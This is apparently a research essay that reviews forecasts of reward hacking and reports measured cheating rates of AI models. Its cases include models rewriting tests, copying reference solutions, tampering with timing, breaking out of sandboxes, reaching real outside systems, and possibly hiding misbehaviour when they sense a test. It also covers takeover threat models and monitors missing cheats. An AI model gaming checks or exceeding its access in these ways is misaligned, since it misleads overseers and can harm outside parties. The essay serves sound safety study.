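Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tool AIs of the kind Karnofsky described would lose out to agents trained by reinforcement learning. One reason was that human supervision would make tools too slow to compete. If a supervisor causes half of a trading system's delay, improving the rest of the system can at most double its speed. The other reason was that agents can improve their own reasoning by choosing which data to examine, how long to compute and what outside tools to use. An agent can also simply answer questions when that works best, so it should do at least as well as a tool.

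Gwern has revised the essay since, so its current wording isn't all from 2016. It now describes reinforcement learning as a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. That fits what developers later did when they pretrained a model on text and then trained it to act. However, the essay mainly forecasts what people would build, and doesn't specifically predict that a language model would tamper with its tests.

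Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, came closer to predicting this in 2022. They distinguished between supervising a system's process, by judging each step of its reasoning, and supervising only its outcomes. With outcome-based systems, they wrote, "we'll eventually have AI that is incentivized to game the outcome evaluations". They thought existing systems were not yet good at gaming them.

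Stuhlmüller and Byun were unsure whether outcome-based or process-based training would become dominant, but they worried that outcome-based training would be hard to abandon because it usually gives better results on whatever people measure. More hopefully, they predicted that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would probably switch to supervising the process for the most important uses, provided the methods were good enough by then.

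In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) imagined a company training one model on many kinds of work, including software development, with rewards from human feedback and other measures of performance. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so a deceptive answer sometimes scores higher than an honest one. A model that understands people and its own training well enough can find those answers, and training reinforces them. Cotra described a model as playing "the training game" when it appears safe and obedient at all times but deceives the judges when that earns more reward.

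Cotra expected such a model to become more patient and harder to read if a company punished it for trying to seize control. She assumed, for the sake of argument, that companies would race ahead with only obvious precautions, and thought an AI takeover more likely than not in that case. But she expected those precautions to be enough for everyday problems, such as prejudiced answers or a model that erratically deletes a whole codebase.

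Ngo, Chan and Mindermann made a similar argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), with more evidence from existing systems. In one case from 2017, people rated a simulated robot on how well it grasped a ball. The robot learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp.

Ngo and colleagues predicted "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a model behaves well most of the time and exploits a flaw only where it predicts nobody will notice. Early cases might be crude and easy to detect. Once developers had penalised the cases they caught, it would be hard to tell whether later models behaved better or had learned which tricks go unnoticed.

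A small experiment in 2024 tested whether a model that learns to exploit one kind of flaw will exploit others. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo four sets of training questions on which a bad answer, such as flattering the user, scored higher than a good one. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to every question, and the researchers trained it on the answer that scored highest. They then tested it on four sets of questions it had not trained on. On average, it gave the bad but high-scoring answer 2.6 times as often as it had before the training.

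The increase ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points and was largest when the model had to choose between a proper program that failed one mistaken test and a program that did little more than return the expected results. Because the questions were multiple choice, the model never had to find a loophole itself. The experiment is evidence that the habit can spread between tasks, but not that models would discover loopholes in open-ended work.

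*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* made a vaguer forecast that predictors would become more self-aware as developers trained them on data influenced by the predictors' own outputs. It also expected models' beliefs to "pull" the world in their direction, but it didn't expect this to turn a model into a classical agent with a goal.

### The opposing case

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected to part of this reasoning in a 2022 essay titled "Reward is not the optimization target". Turner argued that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that this doesn't by itself make high reward the model's goal. The argument fits methods like DeepSeek's, in which the grade affects the model only through the update to its weights.

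This is a strong objection to assuming that a trained model will try to seize control of its own grades. It gives much less reason to expect no reward hacking, because training can reinforce test tampering even in a model with no general goal of scoring well. The objection also doesn't fully refute Cotra's conclusion, since she thought a model might seek control for some other motive.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a broader case for optimism in 2023 and put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. They pointed out that developers can inspect and change every parameter of a model, repeat experiments as often as they like, and directly reinforce the behaviour they want. Nobody has that much control over a child or an employee. I think the last claim is the weak point, because developers reinforce the behaviour their grader scores highly, which is the behaviour they want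 only if the grader is right.

In another reply, this one to Gwern, a commenter accepted that people would build agents but expected most of the intelligence to come from large models trained to predict static data.

### How did the forecasts turn out?

Forecasts get credit in the table only if they specified something that people could later observe. Most of the evidence comes from the training reports and tests described in earlier sections.

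| Forecast | Evidence by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern: agents will displace pure tools | Leading developers train models to act over many steps | Right |
| Ought: systems trained on outcomes will game the evaluations | Microsoft AI caught models looking up original fixes and tampering with tests during training | Right |
| Ought: after trouble, people will switch to supervising process for the most important uses | Microsoft AI closed loopholes and sometimes added an AI judge of the approach, but still graded the outcome | Not so far |
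| Ngo and colleagues: early hacking may be crude | Developers could recognise many of the tricks by reading the attempts | Right |
| Ngo and colleagues: later hacking may be subtler | A fall in detected cheating fits both better behaviour and better concealment | Hard to score |
| Cotra: obvious precautions will solve everyday safety problems | Chatbots became commercially usable, but agents still cheat on ordinary programming tasks | Mixed |
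| Cotra: takeover is likely if companies take only obvious precautions | No takeover, and companies have taken some further precautions | Open |
| *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*: models will become more self-aware | Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest of four models for awareness of being tested | Right in direction, cause unclear |
| *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*: models' beliefs will "pull" the world | No agreed way to measure this | Too vague |
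| Turner: reward does not automatically become a model's goal | Reward hacking can occur with or without such a goal | Open |
| Belrose and Pope: AI is controllable, with about a 1% chance of takeover | Developers can reduce cheating between versions, but have not eliminated it | Open |

Gwern and Ought made the best forecasts, and the two complement each other. Gwern predicted that developers would train agents, and Ought's Stuhlmüller and Byun predicted how training on outcomes would go wrong. Anyone who accepted both forecasts in 2022 would have expected reward hacking in language models, regardless of parameter counts or pretraining loss. But neither forecast gave a rate, and Ought's "eventually" allowed for a much later date. A developer could have used them to decide what to test for, but not to estimate how much a particular model would cheat.

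Cotra, and separately Ngo and colleagues, wrote mostly about models deceiving human judges. Many of the clearest failures since then have involved programs that grade code, where a model can pass by changing a test file and doesn't need to understand anyone's psychology. These failures needed less sophistication than the two arguments' main scenarios suggested, but both arguments also cover flawed automatic scoring, so this counts only slightly against them.

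More sophisticated cases may now be appearing. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated much less when a sentence described the task as part of a benchmark. Ngo and colleagues had cited a 2001 precedent in digital organisms, small self-copying programs that evolved to suppress unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. But the benchmark sentence may have made it clearer that cheating was unacceptable, so the result doesn't establish that the model was hiding anything.

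METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how agents behaved in the incident involving Hugging Face. According to Cotra, now at METR, the two groups found that the agents had developed a universal cheat. This is further evidence against her forecast that obvious precautions would solve everyday problems.

The view of language models as predictors is harder to judge. janus's argument was about models trained only to predict, so later reinforcement learning can't refute it. But reinforcement learning did make the view a poor guide to the newest products, as Hubinger and colleagues had said it might. It remains unsettled whether a modern reasoning model is still a predictor underneath, now predicting text that scores well. The two possibilities Hubinger and colleagues described can produce the same cheating.

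The reply to Gwern about static data was partly right. OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o even though their pretraining losses were almost the same, so reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added a great deal. But both models got their starting abilities from pretraining.

The table doesn't show how reliable this style of forecasting is. People remember these essays partly because some of what they described came true, and nobody has made a comparable list of forgotten predictions. Hindsight can also make earlier evidence look weaker than it was. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says reward hacking was long a theoretical curiosity in classical reinforcement learning, which understates the real cases on Krakovna's list.

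Some later statements explain the change after it happened rather than forecasting it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites an earlier incident in which o1 got out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and this is a reasonable reading of that incident.

### Christiano's warning

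In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

This is close to the argument in Stuhlmüller and Byun's 2022 essay, which gives Christiano and Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for any new ideas in it. The premise about gaming has much better support now than it did then. The step from gaming a grader to taking control of the world is still disputed, and Turner's objection applies to it if the argument assumes that models will want high scores for their own sake.

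Christiano's forecast has a deadline, unlike most of the earlier ones, but he described the probability only as "high". Three years without a takeover would count heavily against the forecast if he meant 80%, but much less if he meant 20%, because he would then have expected no takeover four times out of five.

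## How much do reasoning models and agents cheat?

Researchers predicted reward hacking in language models but did not say how common it would be. Since early 2025, developers and outside groups have measured it many times, reporting rates from less than 0.01% to more than 90%. Much of that variation comes from differences between the tests, so the most useful comparisons are between models given the same test.

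### The first reasoning models

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025), of the research group Palisade, ran an early comparison of reasoning models with other language models. They told the models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any of them. Some models interfered with the game's files instead of playing on. OpenAI's o1-preview tried this in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried it only after a hint that normal play would not work, according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

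A model could take an instruction to win as permission to use any method, so the 37% figure is hard to interpret by itself. The difference between the reasoning models and the others is better evidence, although the reasoning models were also more capable.

Before OpenAI released o3, METR tested it on two sets of more ordinary tasks and found attempts at reward hacking in 1% to 2% of runs, as *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports. In June 2025, METR published separate figures for the two sets. On HCAST, a broad collection of software and reasoning tasks, o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30%.

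o3 cheated about 40 times as often on RE-Bench as on the other set of tasks. One likely reason is that agents working on RE-Bench can read the program that scores them. In one attempt to speed up a program, o3 copied the reference solution's output and later tampered with the time measurement. A comment in its code described the copying as a "cheating route".

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors

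When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes made tests pass by writing programs that only returned the expected values, or by changing the tests to match its output. This usually happened after several honest attempts had failed. Anthropic traced the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning and reduced it before release, but did not report how often it occurred.

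People who tried the model before release had not noticed the problem, but automated classifiers found it in training records. A separate check of the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts found no reward hacking, so even a large sample of ordinary requests could have missed it.

Three months later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gave rates for all three models on the same evaluations. Some of the tasks were impossible because of a hidden fault, such as a mistake in a test.

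| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems prone to cheating, judged by a classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| First training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

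Both new models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on every test, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. On the first set of problems, cheating fell elevenfold from 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 according to the classifier, but only twofold according to the hidden tests. Anthropic had chosen those problems because 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on them, which favours the newer models in the comparison.

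The clearest change was in how the models responded to instructions. Asking 3.7 Sonnet not to cheat made no difference, but the same request cut Sonnet 4's cheating rate from 51% to 7%. Anthropic first published 10% for Sonnet 4 and 5% for Opus 4, then corrected the figures to 7% and 19%, which reversed the order of the two models.

In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when told not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. The earlier Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The summary describes Mythos Preview's rates as lower than those of all previous models, although Sonnet 4 cheated on only 7% when told not to in 2025. Anthropic has probably changed the test since then, so the two sets of results don't form one trend. All four newer rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 attempts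 each. If so, the gap between 45.0% and 37.5% is three attempts.

### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a public test of cheating. It alters the tests in two existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written task description. For example, a description might imply that the answer is 2 while the test requires 3. Models are told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any model that passes must have cheated.

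The benchmark has 103 competition-style problems and 349 tasks from real software projects. Each comes in two versions, one with a test that requires a wrong value and one with two tests that contradict each other. The models could submit up to ten times and got feedback on each failure.

GPT-5 cheated on three of the 103 competition problems with a wrong expected value (2.9%), and on 76% of the software tasks with the same kind of fault. On software tasks with contradictory tests, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, produced only 13 cheating solutions to these tasks across two set-ups, or about 2% if it attempted all 349 tasks in each.

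Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on how often models cheated. On competition problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose instruction and 1% of the time with a strict one that told it to stop and report any faulty tests. o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strict instruction.

When Zhong and colleagues let models end a software task by asking for human help, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, even though that model's original cheating rate was close to those of the other two.

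Models cheated more on impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy than on impossible versions of hard ones. This may be because cheating on a complicated project also takes skill, since the model has to understand the project well enough to make the tests pass.

ImpossibleBench is an unusually clean measure because it needs no judgement about what counts as cheating. But it measures only what a model does when honest work can't succeed. A model that cheats on 76% of these tasks may cheat very rarely in normal use, where most tasks have a solution.

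### Shortcuts on science benchmarks

Cheating is harder to define outside programming. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as a hack if a shortcut replaced the step the problem was meant to test. For example, a model might guess a formula and check only that it fits the facts in the question.

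The rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. On the difficult problems, the rate ranged from 12.3% for Kimi-K3 to 60.4% for GPT-4.1. Between 8.2% and 44.1% of each model's correct answers came from hacks.

Taking a shortcut is a milder fault than changing a test, because the models' instructions never ruled out shortcuts and a user who only wants a number may not mind how the model found it. Shortcuts matter more on the benchmarks, which people use as evidence that models can reason through such problems. When the researchers told three of the stronger models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up, the hack rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9%. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems.

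A panel of AI models judged the solutions, and it made many mistakes. Compared with human experts, it missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it invented in the sample they checked. However, about 35% of that sample were hacks. With the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber missed hacks for any model whose true rate was below about 30%:

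0.17 × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.12, and 0.39 × 0.30 ≈ 0.12

The lower rates in the study could therefore be too high. The error rates also seem to vary with difficulty, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems.

Newer versions of GPT and Gemini used fewer shortcuts than older ones. Claude Opus also improved up to version 4.7, but its shortcut rate then rose from 20.9% to 38.2% in Opus 4.8, and its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 34.0%. Some of this rise may come from the judging, because Opus 4.7 was on the panel of judges and did not judge its own solutions. Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 in a separate comparison with one outside judge.

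### Agents in 2026

More capable agents can do more than change a test, so developers now also check whether they stay within the limits of a task. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to separate an agent from other systems, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

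The fall from 39% is too large to be due to chance in any reasonably sized test. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% means very little, because establishing a gap that small would take tens of thousands of scenarios per model. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. According to cheema, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's in Anthropic's behavioural audit.

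Mythos 5 also broke limits in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. With only 43 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

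These figures are far higher than those Anthropic recorded when its own staff used the models. Claude Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions or access a service illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The rate for Mythos 5 was similar, even though it broke limits in 39% of the sandbox scenarios.

The two rates have different denominators. A completion is one output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during a task. If a task took 500 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean an attempt in up to 5% of tasks. The sandbox test was also designed to tempt the model to exceed its limits, while most ordinary tasks give it no reason to. Monitoring can also miss cases. The AI monitors in ImpossibleBench caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on software tasks.

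Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give a useful rate, because most of those transcripts came from work with no comparable opportunity. The incidents may also have happened more because the models were misinformed about the test than because they were willing to break rules.

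OpenAI has published less about its recent models, but in September 2026 it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Without published rates, outsiders can't compare it with earlier models. The case suggests that public results make progress look smoother than it is, because a developer may never release its worst models.

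Nearly all these tests involve agents working alone. Vaid (2026) studied agents in groups in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, using six frontier models and about 20,000 agents in 17 preregistered experiments. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

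A low rate for single agents is therefore not very reassuring for large teams. If each of 256 agents had an independent 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 92%

Vaid's results suggest that the first cheat could then spread, which a forecast based on single agents would miss.

### Changes from one generation to the next

Cheating seems to have become more common with the first reasoning models. The evidence is Palisade's chess test, the gap between GPT-4.1 and o3 on ImpossibleBench, and Anthropic's account of how 3.7 Sonnet learned to cheat. More controlled comparisons are needed to tell whether reinforcement learning or greater capability caused the increase. Cheating rates have since risen in some models and fallen in others, sometimes by a factor of more than ten.

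| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 80% | Claude Sonnet 4, 7% | 11 times lower |
| ImpossibleBench, software tasks with contradictory tests | o3, 49% | GPT-5, 54% | 1.1 times higher |
| Anthropic's impossible problems, with an instruction not to cheat (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview, 20.0% | 1.9 times lower |
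| Shortcuts on difficult science problems | Claude Opus 4.7, 20.9% | Claude Opus 4.8, 38.2% | 1.8 times higher |
| peralice's test, without the sentence about a benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1, 57% | Claude Fable 5.2, 34% | 1.7 times lower |
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5, 39% | Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.1% | 13 times lower |

Size doesn't explain these changes well. Parameter counts aren't available, so the best rough check on the sandbox results is to compare them with Kaplan's pretraining losses. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the losses he gives for Fable should also apply to Mythos. Between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.243 and the sandbox rate fell by a factor of 12. Between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, the loss fell by almost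 as much, to 0.237, but the rate hardly changed. A forecaster who fitted a smooth curve to earlier losses would have had no reason to expect this.

Whether more capable models cheat more or less depends on the test. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, except for the newer Claude models. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models used more shortcuts. GPT-4.1 had one of the lowest rates in the first study and the highest in the second. Weak models often can't solve a hard science problem but can still guess, whereas cheating on a large software project takes some ability. Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5 below its more capable Opus and Mythos models in its overall alignment assessment, but that assessment covers much more than cheating.

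Comparisons between developers are even less reliable. Each developer chooses its own tasks, instructions and definition of cheating, and a single instruction cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Public examples also depend on which models people have tested. In 2025, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* included many examples from OpenAI and Anthropic but few from Google, and left open whether Google's models cheated less or had been tested less.

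## Is reinforcement learning the cause, or greater capability?

The first reasoning models cheated more than earlier models, but they were also more capable. A forecaster might have predicted the increase from a trend across ordinary models if greater capability caused it, but testing more of those models would not have helped if the cause was reinforcement learning.

The best way to tell these explanations apart is to compare two models built on the same base, only one of which had the training under study. Neither size nor pretraining loss can then explain a difference in how often they cheat. But reinforcement learning also makes a model more capable, so researchers also need to compare the two on tasks where the weaker model is able to cheat.

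### Four pairs of open models

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of downloadable models in eight settings. Three pairs consist of a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart: R1 with DeepSeek-V3, Magistral 1.2 with Mistral Medium 3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The fourth compares two stages of OLMo 3. The model from the earlier stage already wrote out its reasoning, because its developers had fine-tuned it on text from R1 and QwQ-32B.

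Each setting offers an improper way to score well. In one, the model works in sales on the last day of the quarter. It has one valid sale, which is too small to meet its quota, and several invalid ones that it could record anyway. In another, the model must summarise three articles, but one file is empty, and the grading program checks only the format and length of each summary. A model counts as hacking if it invents the missing summary without mentioning the empty file.

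The reasoning-trained model hacked more often in all four pairs. The relative increase was 32% for OLMo, 56% for DeepSeek and up to 170% for the others. If the training had no effect, all four rates would rise by chance about one time in 16. Averaged over the pairs, the rate went up in seven of the eight settings.

Hacking rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. The larger rise in coding makes sense, because the developers had used mathematics and coding problems for reinforcement learning. But relative increases look large when the starting rate is low. For example, a rise from 5% to 20% is a 300% increase, while a rise from 40% to 57% is an increase of about 43%, even though it adds more percentage points.

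The tests were fairly small. Each programming setting used 80 problems. Each result in the sales setting came from 100 runs of the same prompt, so it provides little evidence about other sales tasks. The model pairs are also imperfectly matched, since R1's training included fine-tuning on examples as well as reinforcement learning, and the later OLMo model was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

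### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, on longer tasks for agents. R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning directly from V3's base model. Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, these can all be solved honestly. They cover data processing, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing data from several files.

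In one task, the model had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. A folder that the instructions didn't mention contained the answers. In one run, o3 found the folder and copied the answers in two actions, while an honest solution takes about eight. In another task, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty file.

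V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman gave each model 40 tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, which makes 275 results per model if each task's six steps count separately and each chain counts once. The 95% intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, which match 2 and 38 exploits in 275 results. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

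The breakdown by type of work is less trustworthy. V3's rates range from 0.4% to 0.8%, but each type has about 60 steps, so even one exploit would give a rate of about 1.7%.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models' entire post-training differs. R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning, while V3's post-training relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples. Some of the gap could therefore come from good behavior that V3 learned and R1-Zero didn't. Testing the V3 base model would help settle this, though base models are poor at following instructions.

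OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. The exploit rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o, 6.8% for o1, 7.1% for o3-mini, 8.4% for o4-mini and 11.8% for o3. If o1 shares GPT-4o's base model, as SemiAnalysis states, the two are also a matched pair. The others may have different base models. Thaman doesn't claim that this comparison rules out capability or training data as the cause.

### Could the weaker models have cheated?

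Some models aren't capable enough to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that the models without reasoning training had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, such as the one with the missing article. A model has to get as far as submitting a summary before it can submit a false one. Some of the 301% increase in cheating on coding tasks could therefore come from greater skill.

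*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a minimum level of ability. After reinforcement learning in the same environment, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked 8% of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, hacked 45% to 50% of the time. The small model had also learned much less about what the grader would accept.

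But lack of ability can't explain all of the difference within the matched pairs. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed their settings so that hacking would take little skill. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt reveals which wrong answer will score highest, and the model only has to choose it. In the customer service setting, it only has to leave out the link to a rating form when the customer is angry. Any of the models tested could do either. The 43% increase outside coding is therefore better evidence of a change in inclination to hack than the much larger increase in coding.

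Thaman's results also show how weakly cheating depends on capability among stronger models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o1 solved almost the same share of the tasks, but only o1 used exploits. Across all 13 models, the share of tasks solved explains only about 7% of the variation in exploit rates. This share is an imperfect measure of capability because a copied answer can count as correct.

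Thaman classes the two Claude 4.5 models as having had reinforcement learning only as part of a broader post-training process. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean they had little of it, since Anthropic was expanding its reinforcement learning when it released them. Their results are good evidence that a strong model can have substantial reinforcement learning without hacking often.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had a measured exploit rate of 0%, but with this many results, the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. Thaman also ran harder versions of the tasks, which had the same loopholes but took about twice as many actions to solve honestly. On these, Sonnet 4.5 used exploits 1.8% of the time and Opus 4.5 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks.

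Other comparisons also count against the idea that hacking simply rises with capability. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test with programming problems, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less than its weaker ones. The newer models had also been trained differently, so capability may not be the reason. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. That gap is a rough measure of hacking, because a weak model can also fail the hidden tests by writing a poor program.

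How hard a task is to solve honestly seems to matter more than capability alone. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested hacked more as the tasks got harder. Wu and Tang found something similar when they trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. At first the models rewrote the tests but still failed, because their programs couldn't pass even the rewritten tests. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success, and after about 25 steps went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass.

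When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while the other, which solved fewer of them, did. Both models turned to hacking sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. More capability can therefore reduce hacking if it makes honest work succeed often enough.

### The same training with and without a loophole

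Outside researchers can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of grading mistakes by comparing matched pairs of finished models, because they don't know which mistakes the developers' graders made. They can separate the two by training their own models.

*Steering RL Training* describes the cleanest experiment of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. In one version of the training, the model could replace the function that tested its program with one of its own, and in the other it couldn't. Both versions used the same base model, problems and training algorithm, although the prompts in the first also named the function.

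| Model | Reward hacking when the loophole was available |
|---|---|
| Before this training | Less than 0.1% |
| After training without the loophole | About 0% |
| After training with the loophole | About 79% |

In another 14% of cases, the model trained with the loophole solved the problem correctly but replaced the testing function anyway, without having been told that this was possible.

The update rule from DeepSeek's algorithm, which this experiment also used, helps to explain how such a rare behaviour could take over. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. At 256 answers per step, that is about 18 attempts in the first 80 steps. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a hard problem, and only one passes, by replacing the tests. The average grade is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the advantage of that answer is

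(1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ 3.9

If half of the answers had passed, each passing answer would have had an advantage of only 1. A successful hack is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems that the model can't otherwise solve, which fits what Wu and Tang found. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, hacking took over after about 80 to 100 steps in every run.

A loophole doesn't always have this effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack under reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models were much quicker to extend hacking from one coding problem to others after fine-tuning on examples.

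### Hacking learned from another model's answers

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a model's earlier training can determine whether it later exploits a loophole. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can also pass by changing the target or editing the file that checks the answer. The researchers rewarded any answer that passed the check and separately recorded whether the model had really solved the puzzle.

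Eight open models were first trained with reinforcement learning alone. The reward had the same flaw for all eight, but only two learned to exploit it, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then added a common preliminary step. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write solutions and fine-tuned the models on the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these passed by cheating. o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked when it couldn't find an answer.

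After this fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever hacked. But once reinforcement learning began, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%, so contaminated examples don't have the same effect on every model.

In the most informative comparison, the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B without the cheating solutions. With the same reinforcement learning and flawed reward, hacking stayed near zero, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles without cheating. For this model, the flawed reward led to substantial hacking only after the model had seen a few examples of cheating.

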